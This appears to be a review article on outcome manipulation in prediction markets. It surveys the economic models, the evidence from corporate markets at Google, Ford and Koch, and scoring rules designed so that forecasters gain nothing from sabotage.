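# Outcome manipulation by traders in prediction and betting markets

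## What outcome manipulation is and when it pays

Outcome manipulation means acting on an event so that a bet or forecast on it pays. Examples are a tennis player who bets on her opponent and loses on purpose, and an office worker who bets that a project will miss its deadline and then works slowly. Anyone whose pay depends on the outcome of an event has some reason to influence it. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of the problem in prediction markets, the exchanges on which people trade claims about future events. Those exchanges were small then. The combined monthly volume of the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).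 People can also bet on a wider range of things. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that exchanges registered in the United States listed roughly 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

### How a bet on an event pays

The standard claim on these exchanges is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys one for $0.39 gains $0.61 if the event happens and loses $0.39 if it does not. A bookmaker's bet works the same way in different notation. A $10 stake at decimal odds of 5 returns $50 on a win, so the bettor has in effect bought fifty $1 contracts at $0.20 each, the price being one divided by the odds. (Add up a bookmaker's prices for every possible result and they come to more than $1. The excess is his margin.)

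A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster without requiring her to trade with anyone. She reports a probability r and later receives a sum that depends on r and on what happened, under a formula that maximises her expected pay when she reports her true belief. The quadratic rule, for instance, pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it does not. If she believes the probability is b, her expected pay changes with r at the rate 2(b − r), so it is highest when r equals b. But an honest report of 0.9 earns her $0.99 if the event happens and $0.19 if it does not, so she is 80 cents better off if it happens, much as if she held contracts on it. A market scoring rule turns such a formula into a market in which an automated dealer takes the other side of every trade. Each trader moves the price and later receives the score of her new price minus the score of the previous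 one. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) uses this rule in its model.

Traders and journalists commonly read the price of an event contract as a probability. On 16 October 2004, a $1 contract on John Kerry winning the US presidency cost $0.39 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small teaching exchange at the University of Iowa. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, took this to imply a 39% chance. Anyone who thought Kerry's chance was 50% expected to make 11 cents on each contract and had reason to buy, while anyone who thought it was 30% had reason to sell. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, in a chapter of the same collection, formalize this reasoning for traders with logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. At price p, a trader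 with wealth w and belief e wants to hold w(e − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts. If such traders deal only with one another and have no trading costs, their purchases and sales must cancel out, which happens only when p equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

An average belief can be wrong. The usual check is calibration, which means comparing prices with how often events happen. In a calibrated market, events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Macey and Enriques cite a study by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, which found that prices were informative but skewed, with cheap contracts winning less often than their prices implied. Good calibration does not rule out manipulation. If 100 out of 1,000 ten-cent contracts pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated even if bettors arranged the outcomes of 20 of those 100.

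### One contract, four schemes

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a town's new library opens by 30 June, and settles it using the opening date on the town's website. The price is $0.10. The manager of the building site buys a large number of contracts.

If she then pays for night shifts herself so that the library opens on time, she is manipulating the outcome. If she instead spreads a rumour of an early finish, or keeps buying so that others mistake the rising price for news, and then sells at $0.30, that is price manipulation. Persuading a clerk to post 30 June on the website while the library is still shut would be settlement manipulation, because she would be changing the recorded date without changing when the library opens. If she bought because a confidential schedule showed the crew running ahead, and her job forbids her to trade on it, she has committed insider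 trading, even if she does nothing afterwards to affect the opening or the record.

Macey and Enriques distinguish outcome manipulation from insider trading by the source of the trader's advantage, which for a manipulator lies "not in what she knows but in what she can do". An employee who reads a finished company ranking knows how a contract will settle but can't change the result. A candidate who decides when to quit a race controls the event and has stolen nobody's information. Some people have both advantages. Chakraborty and Das give the example of a congressional staffer, who may know more than the public about a coming vote and may also be able to influence it.

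Terms vary across the literature. Finance scholars use "action-based manipulation" for what Ottaviani and Sørensen call outcome manipulation, and the economist Robin Hanson, an early designer of these markets, calls the harmful kind sabotage. Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026), in *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation*, use "insider trading" to include using inside information to change an outcome. Manipulating the outcome and manipulating the settlement figure overlap when a contract settles on the price of an asset, because that price is both the event and the figure. Dai and colleagues study traders who hold a contract on the price of Bitcoin and trade Bitcoin just before the close. They call this settlement manipulation, and find that the price partly reverts within seconds.

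The distinction matters because betting against a false price, the usual remedy, fails when the outcome itself is manipulated. A price manipulator buys at prices she believes are wrong, and unless she sells in time, she loses money to whoever bet against her. Macey and Enriques therefore regard price manipulation as usually self-defeating. An outcome manipulator can hold her contracts until they settle. A sceptic who sells to her at $0.30 loses money even if he judged correctly that the library would not have opened on time without her intervention.

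### The profit condition

A trader who buys N contracts at an average price p spends Np. If she can raise the probability of the event to q at a cost c, she expects to collect Nq, so the scheme pays when

N(q − p) > c.

Suppose the site manager buys 10,000 contracts at $0.10 each, for $1,000, and spends $2,000 on night shifts that make the opening certain, so that q is 1. She collects $10,000 after spending $3,000, for a profit of $7,000. The people who sold to her lose $9,000, of which $2,000 went to overtime.

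The condition describes someone who plans the whole scheme before buying. It is easier to meet for a bettor who bought in good faith, because her purchase money is spent whether or not she intervenes. Intervening pays her whenever N(q − q₀) > c, where q₀ is the probability if she leaves the event alone. Suppose she paid $0.60 each for 10,000 contracts, bad news has cut the chance to 10%, and $5,000 would make the event certain. Planned from the start, the scheme would lose $1,000, but now that she has bought, intervening leaves her $4,000 better off in expectation than doing nothing. A manipulator's purchase may therefore look innocent because she had no plan to manipulate when she made it.

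A bettor can also profit by preventing an event, which is often easier than bringing it about. A contract that pays if the event doesn't happen costs about 1 − p, and lowering the event's probability to q is worth N(p − q) before costs. Ledgerwood and colleagues consider a basketball player whose team pays him $50,000 for scoring at least 20 points, and who may also hold contracts that pay if he scores fewer. If the contracts would pay him less than $50,000 net of their price, they are a hedge, and he still does better by reaching 20 points. At exactly $50,000 he has no financial reason to prefer either outcome, and above that he earns more by falling short. In the condition, the lost bonus is part of c. When traders on both sides can affect the event, their efforts partly cancel out, and Ottaviani and Sørensen count the cancelled part as waste.

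Expected punishment is also part of c. It equals the chance that the trader is caught multiplied by her loss if she is. With a $50,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, the site manager's $7,000 shrinks to $2,000, and at 14% it falls to zero. Weak penalties deter people only if detection is very likely. If a court takes back the profit and adds a fine of the same size, the scheme still makes money on average when the authorities catch fewer than half of those who try it. But fines are often the smaller part of the threat. Macey and Enriques list dismissal, lost security clearances and professional discipline among the penalties that people with valuable information face, and a well-paid athlete or official could lose a career. Weak supervision removes much of this deterrent, and Ledgerwood and colleagues doubt that event contracts can be supervised closely, since one-off events give investigators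 little normal trading for comparison.

### Which events are most exposed

Manipulation earns the most per dollar staked when contracts are cheap. A $1,000 stake buys 10,000 contracts at $0.10 but only about 1,111 at $0.90, so a trader who makes the event certain gains $9,000 at the lower price and about $111 at the higher one. Favourites are also at risk of being made to fail, because when a bet on success costs $0.95, a bet on failure costs roughly $0.05.

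A low price doesn't make an event easy to bring about, though. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a given effort shifts the log-odds of the event, log(π/(1 − π)), by a fixed amount, so it moves the probability π at a rate of π(1 − π). That rate is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 10% chance, so in this model the long shot is harder to shift. The exception is an event that is unlikely only because nobody has chosen to do it, such as a chief executive using an odd word on an earnings call. For such an event, c may be close to zero.

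Macey and Enriques call events of this sort corruption-prone, meaning that the payoff depends on something that one or more market participants can materially influence, themselves or through people they have influence over. They consider narrower events more dangerous. It is hard for any one person to control a team's record over a season, but a single decision may determine the first penalty or the next substitution. Hanson, in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection, adds that the people able to do the damage and the people with money to bet on it have to find each other in secret. Writing in 2006, he knew of nobody who had profited from sabotage through a financial market. The closest case he could find was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who in 2002 put $20,000 into options that would gain if the company's share price fell and then set off a destructive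 program in a thousand of its computers. The program did $3 million of damage, but backup systems saved the data. Duronio's control over the computers gave him almost no control over the share price, which did not fall, and the company soon identified him.

The remaining limit is on N. An exchange's order book holds a finite number of offers at rising prices, so a large buyer pays a higher average price. If the site manager finds 2,000 contracts at $0.10, 3,000 at $0.20 and 5,000 at $0.40, her average price is $0.28 and her profit falls from $7,000 to $5,200. If only the first 2,000 are on offer, her gain before costs is $1,800, which is less than the night shifts would cost, so she would lose money.

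Automated dealers impose a similar cap on winnings, because each further share a trader buys costs more. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models traders who take this into account when they size their bets. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to certainty, and is right, can win at most b × ln(1/p) from the dealer, where b is a sum that the sponsor fixes in advance. With b at $500 and a starting price of $0.10, the cap is about $1,150, which is again too little to pay for the night shifts.

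Thin trading only partly protects against manipulation. Macey and Enriques report that bets on Nicolás Maduro losing power in Venezuela by 31 January 2026 turned $38,533, at an average price of about 7.4 cents, into a profit of roughly $485,000, apparently without moving the price much. Those bets are suspected of relying on inside knowledge, but someone able to cause the event could have bought the same contracts. Usually, events that one bettor could easily disrupt, such as an office deadline, attract little betting, while events that attract a lot of money, such as a national election, are hard for one bettor to influence. The dangerous contracts are narrow ones that still draw heavy betting, and these are common in sport.

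### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how often people act on this incentive and what happens when they do. Economic models show which way the incentives run under their assumptions, some of which are strong. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that each trader can influence the event but takes the market price as given, which they concede is perhaps unrealistic, and they leave measuring real manipulation to others. Experiments can establish cause and effect because the researcher decides who has a reason to interfere. But the stakes are usually small, and many of the best-known experiments let people push the price but not influence the event.

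Court and enforcement records show people changing real events for money, often with detailed evidence of their messages and payments. But these records cover only the manipulators who were caught, who are likely to be the careless and greedy ones. It is hard to say how many others there are. Macey and Enriques cite estimates that insider trading in shares occurs in about one merger in five and one earnings announcement in twenty, at least four times the rate of prosecution, but the ratio may differ for fixed events.

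In statistical studies, researchers have to infer manipulation from patterns in thousands of contests or trades, including ones that were never investigated. Dai and colleagues, who can see every account's trades on a public ledger, classify accounts as manipulators if they made money in the periods when manipulation seemed most likely. They say they rely on realised profits, not observed intent, so a trader who was merely lucky in those minutes could be misclassified.

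## Models of traders who can change the result, and data from company markets

The profit condition describes a single manipulator. In a company market, many employees may bet on a project that each of them can help or hinder, and each knows that the others can too. Ottaviani and Sørensen model employees who disagree about a project's chances, while Chakraborty and Das model two people who together decide the result. The best field data come from markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their own staff.

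### Employees who bet on their own project

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a project with a deadline and a contract that pays 1 if the team meets it. Employees start with different opinions about its chances, and each also sees some private evidence, such as how a week of testing went. Each then chooses how many contracts to hold and how much effort to put into changing the project's chances. An effort of m adds m to the log-odds of success and costs c(m). Negative effort is sabotage, and it costs as much as helping the project by the same amount. The cost rises at an increasing rate as effort grows in either direction. Everyone can infer the combined effect of the evidence and the efforts from the price, so any remaining disagreement comes from their initial opinions.

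The employees dislike risk. Each has a coefficient of risk aversion, A, and at given odds an employee with twice the A makes a bet half as large, however rich she is. If she believes that the project will succeed with probability π and the price is p, her best holding is

x = (1/A) × [log(π/(1 − π)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

A positive x is a bet on success and a negative x a bet on failure. With that bet in place, the chance to trade is worth D/A to her in money, where

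D = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

D is zero when she agrees with the price and grows as she moves away from it. A little more effort raises π at the rate π(1 − π), and working that through the formula shows that D changes at the rate π − p. She keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

c′(m) = (π − p)/A.

The marginal cost of an employee's manipulation therefore equals the gap between her belief and the price, divided by her risk aversion. Employees who are more optimistic than the market price implies help the project, and those who are more pessimistic sabotage it. An employee whose belief matches the price does neither, because she has no bet to protect. Less risk-averse employees manipulate more because they bet more.

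Suppose two traders both have A equal to 1, and that after all the evidence and effort, one puts the chance of success at 0.5 and the other at 0.1. Because they are equally risk-averse, the log-odds of the price are the average of theirs. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, whose geometric mean is 1/3, so the price is 0.25. Each holds about 1.1 contracts, on opposite sides. Let effort cost m²/2, so that its marginal cost is m. The optimist then chooses m = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the pessimist chooses m = 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15.

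The two efforts leave a net push of 0.10 towards success. Without it, the price would have been about 0.232, so the push made an unlikely success slightly more likely. Together, the traders spent 0.0425 on their efforts. The optimist alone could have produced the same shift for 0.005; the traders spent the rest cancelling out each other's efforts.

The optimist tries harder because he expects his effort to achieve more, since the same push in log-odds moves an even chance further than a 10% one. The pessimist thinks the project is almost certain to fail anyway, so sabotage hardly improves his bet. Above a price of one half, the pessimist tries harder. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 the price is 0.75. The optimist thinks success is nearly assured and adds only 0.15, while the pessimist takes away 0.25, so a likely success becomes less likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this pattern holds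 for any two traders with equal risk aversion, that the efforts cancel exactly at a price of one half, and that the net push is never strong enough to turn an underdog into a favourite.

The model assumes that sabotage and help take equal effort, and that employees have nothing at stake except their bets. Both assumptions matter a good deal for a real office. Sabotage will often take less effort than help, and the pessimists can then win at prices below one half as well. A bonus for finishing on time would give all employees, including the pessimists, a reason to help.

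### Two people who bet and then vote

When only a few people control an event, each has to consider what the others will do. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), give the full version of a model they outlined in 2014. Alice and Bob each hold a private opinion, up or down, on some question, such as whether a lecturer is good. Alice trades first, against an automated dealer whose opening price is 0.50. Bob may then trade, or may not turn up. Afterwards both vote, and the contract pays the average vote, which is $1 if both vote up, $0.50 if they split and nothing if both vote down. If Bob has not traded, he votes honestly.

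Chakraborty and Das had a real case in mind, an earlier experiment in which students bet on the ratings that students would give to their instructors. They also point to Augur, a platform on which the people who vote on how a contract settles may hold the contract themselves. (There the vote decides the ruling and not the event, so bending it would be settlement manipulation.)

The game is easiest to solve from the end. If Alice has pushed the price up, she gains from a high result and votes up, whatever she thinks of the lecturer. Bob can infer this from the price, so he knows that his own vote will decide the result. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the price from Alice's figure a to the true result v earns (v − a)². Bob can make v equal to 1 by voting up or 0.5 by voting down, and he prefers whichever is further from a. The midpoint is 0.75, so he votes up if a is below 0.75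 and down if it is above. If Alice has pushed the price down, he chooses between 0 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8.

If Alice expects Bob to trade, she therefore moves the price to exactly 0.75, the highest price at which he will still vote up with her. Bob then moves it to 1, and both vote up. On a contract worth $1, she makes 18.75 cents and he makes 6.25 cents, a 75 to 25 split, and the dealer pays both. If she had moved the price to 0.80, Bob would have voted down and she would have lost 9 cents.

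Alice and Bob collude without communicating, and Bob's opinion of the lecturer plays no part in this. Alice uses her own opinion only to guess Bob's. He will vote honestly if he stays out of the market, so she picks the direction she thinks he would then vote.

Her alternative is to forecast, setting the price at the average vote she expects. This is better for her if she is confident that Bob will stay out of the market. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob likes the lecturer, Chakraborty and Das calculate that she forecasts only when the chance that he stays out is above 95.37%. At 97% she sets the price at about $0.86. Anyone who knows the set-up can then work out her own opinion from the price, provided that her opinion is some guide to his. At 95% she goes back to $0.75, a price that is the same for a wide range of beliefs. The threshold depends on how sure she is about Bob,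 but under the quadratic rule it is never below about 87%, so a one-in-seven chance that the other decider will trade is enough to produce collusion.

That is a worrying result for small groups, though it assumes that players reason several steps ahead, which real players may not do. In *Improving decisions with market information*, Dianat and Siemroth (2021) ran a laboratory market in which a manager had to learn the state of a project from workers' trades. The design that theory favoured led to worse decisions than its rival until the experimenters advised participants on how the market was supposed to work. Students who need such advice might not reach 0.75.

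More voters also weaken the collusion. If other people vote honestly and do not trade, Alice and Bob can no longer guarantee a result, and Bob's opinion matters again. When Alice colludes in this larger game, she sets a price at which Bob's belief determines whether he goes along with her, so his choice reveals that belief. Adding traders who cannot vote weakens the collusion much less. Under a market scoring rule, later prices do not affect a trader's pay, so outsiders who trade after Bob have no effect on the collusion. Chakraborty and Das leave open what happens if outsiders trade between Alice and Bob.

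### Whether prices become less accurate

Outcome manipulation can make a market less useful even while making its closing prices more accurate. In Chakraborty and Das's game, Bob picks the result and then moves the price to match it. Whenever he trades, the final price therefore equals the result exactly, and anyone judging the market by its closing prices would find it perfectly accurate.

Earlier prices are less accurate if the other traders do not expect the manipulation. In the collusive version of the game, Alice's contract costs $0.75. If Bob trades half the time and has a 75% chance of liking the lecturer, the contract pays about $0.94 on average, so anyone who read the price as a forecast would underestimate the payout by about $0.19.

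Traders who expect manipulation can allow for it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, all employees know that their colleagues are working on the project, and the price reflects both their total effort and the evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that this result depends on the form of risk aversion they assume, and that in general they would expect some bias.

Prices can become less informative even when they are well calibrated. If each event in a large set has a 5% chance of happening and fixers make one in ten certain, 14.5% of the contracts on those events pay out. If traders know about the fixers but can't tell which events they have chosen, every contract costs $0.145 and the prices are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error rises from 0.0475 to 0.124. Some of that error disappears when the fixers start to buy and the prices of their chosen events climb, but this doesn't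 help a manager who needed the forecast a month earlier.

Often the sponsor of a market instead wants to know how the event would have gone if nobody had bet on it. In the two-trader example above, the price of 0.25 is close to the figure without betting, about 0.232. In the collusive game, the price predicts the lecturer's rating perfectly, but the rating no longer reflects the teaching, so the price is nearly useless for this purpose. The Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues study have a similar gap between the recorded price and what it would have been without betting.

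Outcome manipulation drives honest traders away, which may be its greatest harm, but neither model includes this effect. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, all the employees stay in the market, and in Chakraborty and Das's, the dealer has to accept every trade. On an ordinary exchange, people who expect to lose often to fixers will offer worse prices or stop trading, and the market loses their information about every event, including those that nobody has fixed. Price manipulation may have the opposite effect. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argue that it attracts informed traders, who profit by correcting the price.

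### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Company markets are a natural place to look for outcome manipulation, since the traders often do the work they are betting on. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed trading records from three of the largest company markets. One of the three companies was Koch Industries, a basic-materials group, which they call "Firm X" in the version published in 2015.

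| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, questions for fun | Weekly car sales, focus-group verdicts on new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Prizes | $10,000 a quarter, by raffle | Several $100 gift certificates, by lottery | None, but managers publicised the best traders |
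| Market's mean squared error against experts' | 27% lower (demand for products) | 26% lower (car sales) | 8% and 9% lower (two types of market) |

The markets beat the experts at all three companies, although the comparisons differ in quality. Ford had professional forecasters whose figures guided its production plans, but the data cover only six models over 13 weeks, and such a gap could arise by chance about one time in ten. The statistical evidence is much stronger at Google and Koch, but the experts there had less reason to try hard. They chose the ranges people would bet on, aiming to make each equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred a forecast from those ranges.

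Prices were less reliable where employees had the most control over the outcome. At Google, contracts on good news for the company were overpriced, mainly in markets on whether teams would finish projects on time. A $0.50 contract on timely completion paid out about $0.25 on average. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no statistically significant optimism in markets on product quality or demand, and prices for outside news tended to be pessimistic. At Koch, where nearly all the questions concerned outside events, they found almost no bias. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz reports the same optimism in a second internal market, which he launched at Google in 2020.

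The details suggest that this pattern came from hopeful employees rather than secret sabotage, although sabotage would also make projects finish late more often than the prices implied. Members of a project's team and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, were more likely than others to bet on success, though they were the people best placed to cause a delay. Newly hired staff were more optimistic than their colleagues. The day after Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual, which is hard to explain by sabotage. The bias also faded over the two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz take seriously the possibility that some team members bet on their own projects to impress their managers, but this would be manipulation of prices rather than outcomes.

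The insiders' profits are a rough test for manipulation. An employee who bets on a project and then makes the bet come true should win more often than the price implies, whichever side she takes. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the trades of team members and their friends were not systematically profitable. A few successful manipulators could still be hidden in that average, but manipulation can't have been both common and effective.

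Neither Cowgill and Zitzewitz nor Schwarz reports an employee changing a result to win a bet, but they do describe managers changing a result in response to a market price. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. A senior executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and said that managers had looked into the problem and changed their plans. They filled the post that quarter. Anyone who had bet against a hire because the search was going badly would have lost money, despite being right about the search. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies in which senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project.

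### People who bet on themselves

Traders have the most control over an outcome when it is their own behaviour. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, users open markets on questions such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covers 6,150 such markets from 1,660 users. Each user decided the outcome, could trade on it and usually reported the result. Users did the thing in question 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. The gap was 0.9 points for comparable markets on outside events.

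This excess came mainly from other traders. It appeared within a day of trading even in markets where the user never traded, so other people's confidence in her was enough to cause it. Her own trades tended to correct the price, supplying 38% of its eventual movement towards the result, compared with 9% for creators of markets on outside events. She may have known how the thesis was going, or she may have bet first and then behaved to match, and the trading records would look the same in either case.

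In Chakraborty and Das's game, prices should end near 0 or 1 if the people who decide an outcome trade to the limit of their advantage. The data here fit that prediction poorly. The person who decided the outcome had traded in 60% of these markets, yet 37% of them closed at prices between 0.20 and 0.80, compared with 17% of markets on outside events. Most users, it seems, did not fully exploit their control, at least for play money and with friends or followers watching.

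### What small prizes leave untested

The stakes in company markets were also tiny. Google's prize fund came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter. Winnings bought only raffle tickets, so even a trader who rigged a market might collect nothing. Ford offered less, and Koch offered no money at all. In terms of the profit condition, the gain from rigging a project's outcome was at most a better chance of a modest prize, while the cost included the risk of dismissal. The lack of known sabotage in these markets therefore doesn't show that employees would refuse to do it for $50,000.

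Career concerns also discouraged employees from sabotaging their own projects. Google's goals were public inside the company, and employees met four times a year to review them, so colleagues saw when a team missed a deadline. An engineer who bet against her own project stood to lose far more from its failure than she could win from the bet. Outside the company the balance can differ, for instance for a contractor who is about to leave or an employee who can bet large sums on a public exchange under a false name.

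The companies also chose what people could bet on. Google ran markets on just over 60% of its quarterly goals and left out those that needed secrecy. It avoided the topics that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because an accurate forecast would have been inside information. The data therefore exclude the most valuable targets for a manipulator.

A direct test would open markets on a randomly chosen set of goals and compare how those goals and the remaining ones turned out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to do this at Google, but they calculated that there were too few suitable goals to detect a market's effect on results unless it was implausibly large. They expect that most other companies would face the same problem.

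## Payment rules that do not reward a forecaster for doing harm

A company that wanted to pay its forecasters more than token prizes would need some assurance that they won't wreck a project to earn the money. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked whether a payment rule alone can provide that assurance. Their examples were a market on terrorist attacks, which might reward a terrorist, and a company market on a product release, which might reward a saboteur. The principal is the person or body that commissions the forecast. A payment rule is principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act in ways that leave the principal worse off.

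### Why accuracy scores reward sabotage

Suppose a company uses the quadratic rule, which deducts the square of the forecaster's error from $1, and an engineer thinks her project has an 80% chance of succeeding. If she reports 0.8, she receives $0.96 on success and $0.36 on failure, which averages $0.84. If she makes sure the project fails and reports zero, she receives $1.00.

Sabotage is therefore worth 16 cents to her, and it would be worth 25 cents if the project had a 50% chance of success. Because the score rewards certainty about either outcome, she would also earn $1.00 by making success certain, but that is usually harder.

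Once she has reported 0.8, she earns 60 cents more if the project succeeds, so she has no reason to harm it. The danger comes from a forecaster who plans the sabotage before she reports, or one whose honest report is below one half.

### Adding a bonus for success

The principal can remove the incentive by adding a flat $1 to the score whenever the project succeeds. For a report of r, the payments become

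1 + 2r − r² on success, and 1 − r² on failure.

Because the bonus is the same for every report, it does not affect which report is best. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports r expects 1 + 2pr − r² dollars. This is highest, at 1 + p², when r equals p. The engineer now expects $1.64 if she reports honestly and leaves the project alone. If she guarantees failure, she gets $1.00, so sabotage costs her 64 cents.

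A bonus of less than $1 would not remove the incentive to sabotage. Someone who reports zero receives $1 on failure and, without the bonus, nothing on success, so she needs the full dollar to be indifferent between the two. Even with the full bonus, the deterrent is weak for a forecaster who thinks success is unlikely. If she puts the chance of success at 10%, she expects $1.01 from reporting honestly and $1.00 from sabotage.

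The same rule can be described as a purchase. The principal gives the forecaster $1 and lets her buy contracts that pay $1 each on success, at a price that starts at zero and rises by 50 cents per contract. She stops buying when the price in dollars reaches her probability of success. If that probability is 0.8, she buys 1.6 contracts for a total of $0.64, which leaves her with $1.96 on success and $0.36 on failure. She can bet as much as she likes on success but has no way to bet on failure.

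Honest reporting under this rule depends on the forecaster being risk-neutral, but the protection against sabotage holds regardless of her attitude to risk. Whatever she reports, success pays her at least as much as failure, so she cannot benefit from causing a failure if she prefers more money to less.

### The general condition

Every proper scoring rule for two outcomes corresponds to a convex function G (one whose slope never falls). A forecaster who reports probability r receives G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) calls this the Schervish representation. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports it honestly expects to receive G(p).

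The payment for success minus the payment for failure is G′(r), so the rule is principal-aligned exactly when G′ is never negative. This means that an honest forecaster's expected pay never falls as success becomes more likely. The ordinary quadratic score does not meet this condition, because G is 1 − p + p² and its slope, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half. With the bonus, G is 1 + p² and its slope, 2p, is never negative, so the rule is principal-aligned.

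Because the slope of G is lowest at zero, a designer only has to check the payments for a report of zero. The logarithmic rule fails this check however large the bonus is, because someone who reports a tiny chance and then sees the event happen can lose an unlimited amount. A principal could fix this by refusing reports below 1% and paying a bonus of about 4.6 times the sum that scales the rule's payments.

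Shi and colleagues characterise all principal-aligned proper scoring rules, including those for more than two outcomes. The condition becomes much stricter if the forecaster might be able to bring about any mix of outcomes. Suppose two forecasts promise the principal the same expected value but the rule pays more for one of them. A forecaster could then profit by giving up a slightly better prospect for the one that pays more. Honest pay can therefore depend only on the expected value to the principal. If the forecaster reports that value as m and the principal ends up with u, the payment must have the form

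g(m) + (u − m)g′(m),

where g is convex and never decreasing. Setting u to 1 for success and 0 for failure gives back the two-outcome rule.

This restricts what the principal can ask. Suppose that a new library is worth 100 to a town if it opens in June, 50 in September and nothing in December. A certain September opening and an even chance of June or December are both worth 50 on average, so the town can't pay a forecaster to tell it which to expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, find a similar limit for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. To get honest recommendations, the principal has to give or sell the expert shares in the project, and can then strictly reward honesty only about expected utility. (With several experts, Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes their incentive to steer the decision by scoring them against one another.)

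Shi and colleagues also extend their model to forecasters who can take only certain actions, which allows more payment rules. If the site manager can delay the library but can't speed it up, she can't turn a certain September opening into a chance of a June one. The rule then only has to pay her at least as much for an earlier opening as for a later one, whatever she reported. The town could ask her for the probability of each month and pay her according to any accuracy score that runs from $0 to $1, plus $2 if the library opens in June or $1 if it opens in September.

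### The cost with many forecasters

Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism costs on the order of n times as much in the worst case as one without that protection. The comparison must be between mechanisms that reward honest thought equally strongly, and their erratum defines a measure of that strength. A rule provides incentive c if, for any fixed report a forecaster might make without thinking, there is some belief at which honesty would earn her at least c more. For the quadratic score, c is $0.25, because someone who always reports 0.5 loses that much when she is certain of the outcome.

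An ordinary market scoring rule gives every trader this incentive at little cost to the principal. The principal pays each trader for the improvement in the score, and these payments add up to the final score minus the opening score, however many people trade. An opening price of 0.50 scores 0.75 and a perfect final price scores 1, so the principal pays at most $0.25 for the whole market.

An aligned mechanism can't spread one payment over many people in this way. Suppose that nobody should expect to lose money by taking part. A forecaster who always reports zero then expects a payment of at least zero when failure is certain, and under an aligned rule her expected payment can't fall as success becomes more likely. At some belief, a forecaster must expect to earn at least c more by reporting honestly than by always reporting zero. Expected pay for honest reports also never falls as success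 becomes more likely, so each forecaster who is sure of success must expect at least c. Ten such forecasters cost at least $2.50 in total, which is ten times the ordinary market's maximum cost.

The ordinary market costs little to run because part of what its traders win comes from other traders. But a trader in it can bet on failure, which alignment forbids. A trader who moves the price from 0.80 to zero gains $0.64 if the project fails and loses $0.96 if it succeeds. Paying only one forecaster, chosen at random, would bring the cost back down, but with ten forecasters it would also cut each one's incentive to a tenth.

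The worst case, in which everyone is confident of a good outcome and is right, matters more for some events than for others. It may be rare for a risky product launch, and a company whose product has just succeeded can probably afford the payment. With terrorism, the good outcome is that no attack happens, which is close to certain in most months, so a panel of forecasters would collect nearly the full amount almost every time.

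### Workers who predict their own effort

The people doing a task often know the most about when it will finish, and they can always delay it. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a worker who shares what she knows with a manager, who then predicts how long a task will take. The worker can slow down or pretend that a finished task is unfinished, but she can't work faster than her best pace. Bacon and colleagues look for a scoring system under which she shares her information and works at full speed, the manager reports the true average completion time, and the two gain nothing by colluding.

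A score based only on accuracy can reward delay. Suppose a task will take either two or six days at full speed, with equal chances. An honest manager predicts four and is off by two days either way. If the worker agrees to take six days whatever happens, the manager can predict six and be exactly right. Paying the worker 2r − t, where r is the predicted time and t the actual time, does encourage speed. But it also pays her more when the prediction is longer, so she withholds information that would shorten it.

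In the systems that work, the worker's score and the manager's are both proper rules for the average time, and neither the worker's score nor the two scores combined ever rise when the task takes longer. For a task with a ten-day limit, one member of the family that Bacon and colleagues give would pay each of them

(10 − t)² − (r − t)²

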